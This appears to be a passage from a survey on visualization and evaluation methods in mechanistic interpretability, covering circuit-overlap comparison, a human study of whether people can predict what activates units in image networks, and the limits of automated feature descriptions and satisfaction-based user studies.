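Comparing graphs would help researchers notice inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. An interface could overlay the two graphs and highlight what is active in only one. Hohman and colleagues compared black and brown bears in a similar way, and suggested that future work could display the differences, union and intersection of several graphs.

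CircuitKIT offers part of this. Its comparison mode can show circuits from different tasks, discovery methods or random samples of data side by side, with heatmaps of their overlap and charts of how well their scores agree. The usual measure of overlap is the number of components two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. This can be high by chance. Two random circuits that each contain 70% of a network's components would share about 49% of them and cover about 91% between them, an overlap of about 0.54.

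Overlap can also be low simply because the circuits being compared contain different kinds of components. Seth and colleagues compared circuits from six discovery methods with a published list of 15 attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses to pick the right name. One method's circuit scored 0.89 and 1.00 on the two faithfulness tests but had no overlap with the list. A picture of the network shows that twelve of the circuit's top fifteen components were feed-forward parts, which the list doesn't include, so at most three could have matched. Heatmaps of overlap help researchers find such disagreements, but researchers then need to see which components differ and what they do.

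Mechanistic researchers could also borrow the practice of studying what users need before choosing a display. Ameisen and colleagues report that their graphs take considerable time and effort to understand, and they hope for better visualization tools. How much to prune a graph, for example, depends on the task. For one prompt, a graph of 55 nodes scored 0.70 on a measure of completeness, and one of 236 nodes scored 0.87. A researcher looking for the main path might prefer the small graph, while an auditor looking for an unexpected influence might need the large one. Watching both at work, as the CNNVis and ActiVis teams did with their users, would show which graph helps with which task.

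### Measuring whether people understand a unit

The best template for a controlled test of a display comes from machine learning researchers. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether people can predict what activates a unit in an image network, to find out whether units are easier to understand in larger or newer networks.

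Each participant saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They then saw two new photos and chose the one they thought activates the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In one condition, the 18 example images were real photos, and in the other they were synthetic images like those in Summit. The network's activations determine the right answer, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what the unit means.

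The experiment covered nine networks, from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million learned weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million photos and others on 400 million. The researchers picked units at random to avoid favoring ones with an obvious meaning. Crowd workers had to pass practice trials before answering 40 real questions, with five easy ones mixed in to catch inattentive participants. At least 63 people per network passed all the checks, and 30 people saw each unit.

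The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people on 767 units, and 76,000 of these passed the quality checks. With real photos as examples, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. No network was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs were slightly harder. The researchers also made synthetic images for seven of the nine networks, and these helped less than real photos in all seven. The other two networks were vision transformers, for which there was no generally accepted way to make such images.

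The 80% accuracy came from an easy version of the test, where the two new photos were those that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with photos that were less extreme, starting at the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it was close to chance. People had learned to recognize a unit's extreme cases but understood much less about its ordinary behavior.

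These results apply directly to Summit, which shows synthetic images in its main view and real photos only when the user points at a channel. The experiment suggests showing real photos in the main view and synthetic images on hover, and adding photos that activate the channel moderately. But it can't show whether a network uses a unit, since participants could perfectly predict which images activate the channels for people even if ablating those channels left the score for "tench" unchanged. The participants also weren't experts, and experts might have done better.

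### Whether automatic descriptions make displays unnecessary

Nobody can inspect 30 million features, so a skeptic might argue that language models should describe features and read the graphs, and that better displays for people are wasted effort. Ameisen and colleagues partly anticipate this argument, writing that their features must make sense to humans but that it may one day be enough if AI systems can interpret them. Automation is also progressing. For example, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) bases descriptions on interventions instead of top examples alone.

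So far, automatic descriptions have been useful but unreliable. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from them but generally found human labels more reliable. In ConceptViz, the description of the "plant" feature omitted its response to factories, and in Concept Explorer (2026), some descriptions wrongly treated the prompt's markup as part of the text.

People make similar mistakes when they see the same evidence. Ameisen and colleagues looked at examples of text that activated one feature and concluded that it represented sums ending in 5. It responded instead to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. These sums end in 5, but so does 7 + 8. The team noticed the mistake by plotting the feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A language model that saw only the text examples could easily have made the same error, which a person could have corrected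 by looking at the plot.

Automation will therefore probably reduce the need for people to label features one by one, but not the need to check the labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, lists automated interpretability as one of six research orientations. The review covers proposed guardrails and ways to combine automated and human analysis.

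Researchers have also proposed replacing the human judges in tests like that of Zimmermann and colleagues with automatic measures. Testing every unit in GoogLeNet with people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, so the team released its data to help others develop such measures. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposes a computed version of the task. But researchers would still need human answers to check whether the computed scores match what people understand.

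### Whether user studies measure anything but satisfaction

Mechanistic researchers might also doubt that user studies have much to offer, because people can like a display that misleads them. The evaluations of ConceptViz in 2025 and of SAEfarer and NeuroViz in 2026 give good reason for this doubt, because they mostly recorded opinions and usability ratings and did not establish whether users reached correct conclusions about a network.

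This problem comes from the questions those studies asked. Zimmermann and colleagues avoided it by asking something with a measurable answer. Researchers could do the same for attribution graphs by showing participants a graph with two features marked and asking which one, if removed, would lower the model's score more. They would then remove each feature to check the answers.

The study should test the graph's accuracy as well as how well participants read it, because someone who reads a wrong graph correctly will still reach a wrong answer. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in their graphs with the effect on the second feature of ablating the first, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Suppose that choosing by a graph's influence scores gave the right feature in 90% of pairs, but participants who saw the graph chose correctly in only 60%. Most of their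 mistakes would come from reading the display. If another group saw the same scores in a plain ranked list and got 85% right, the researchers should use the list for this task.
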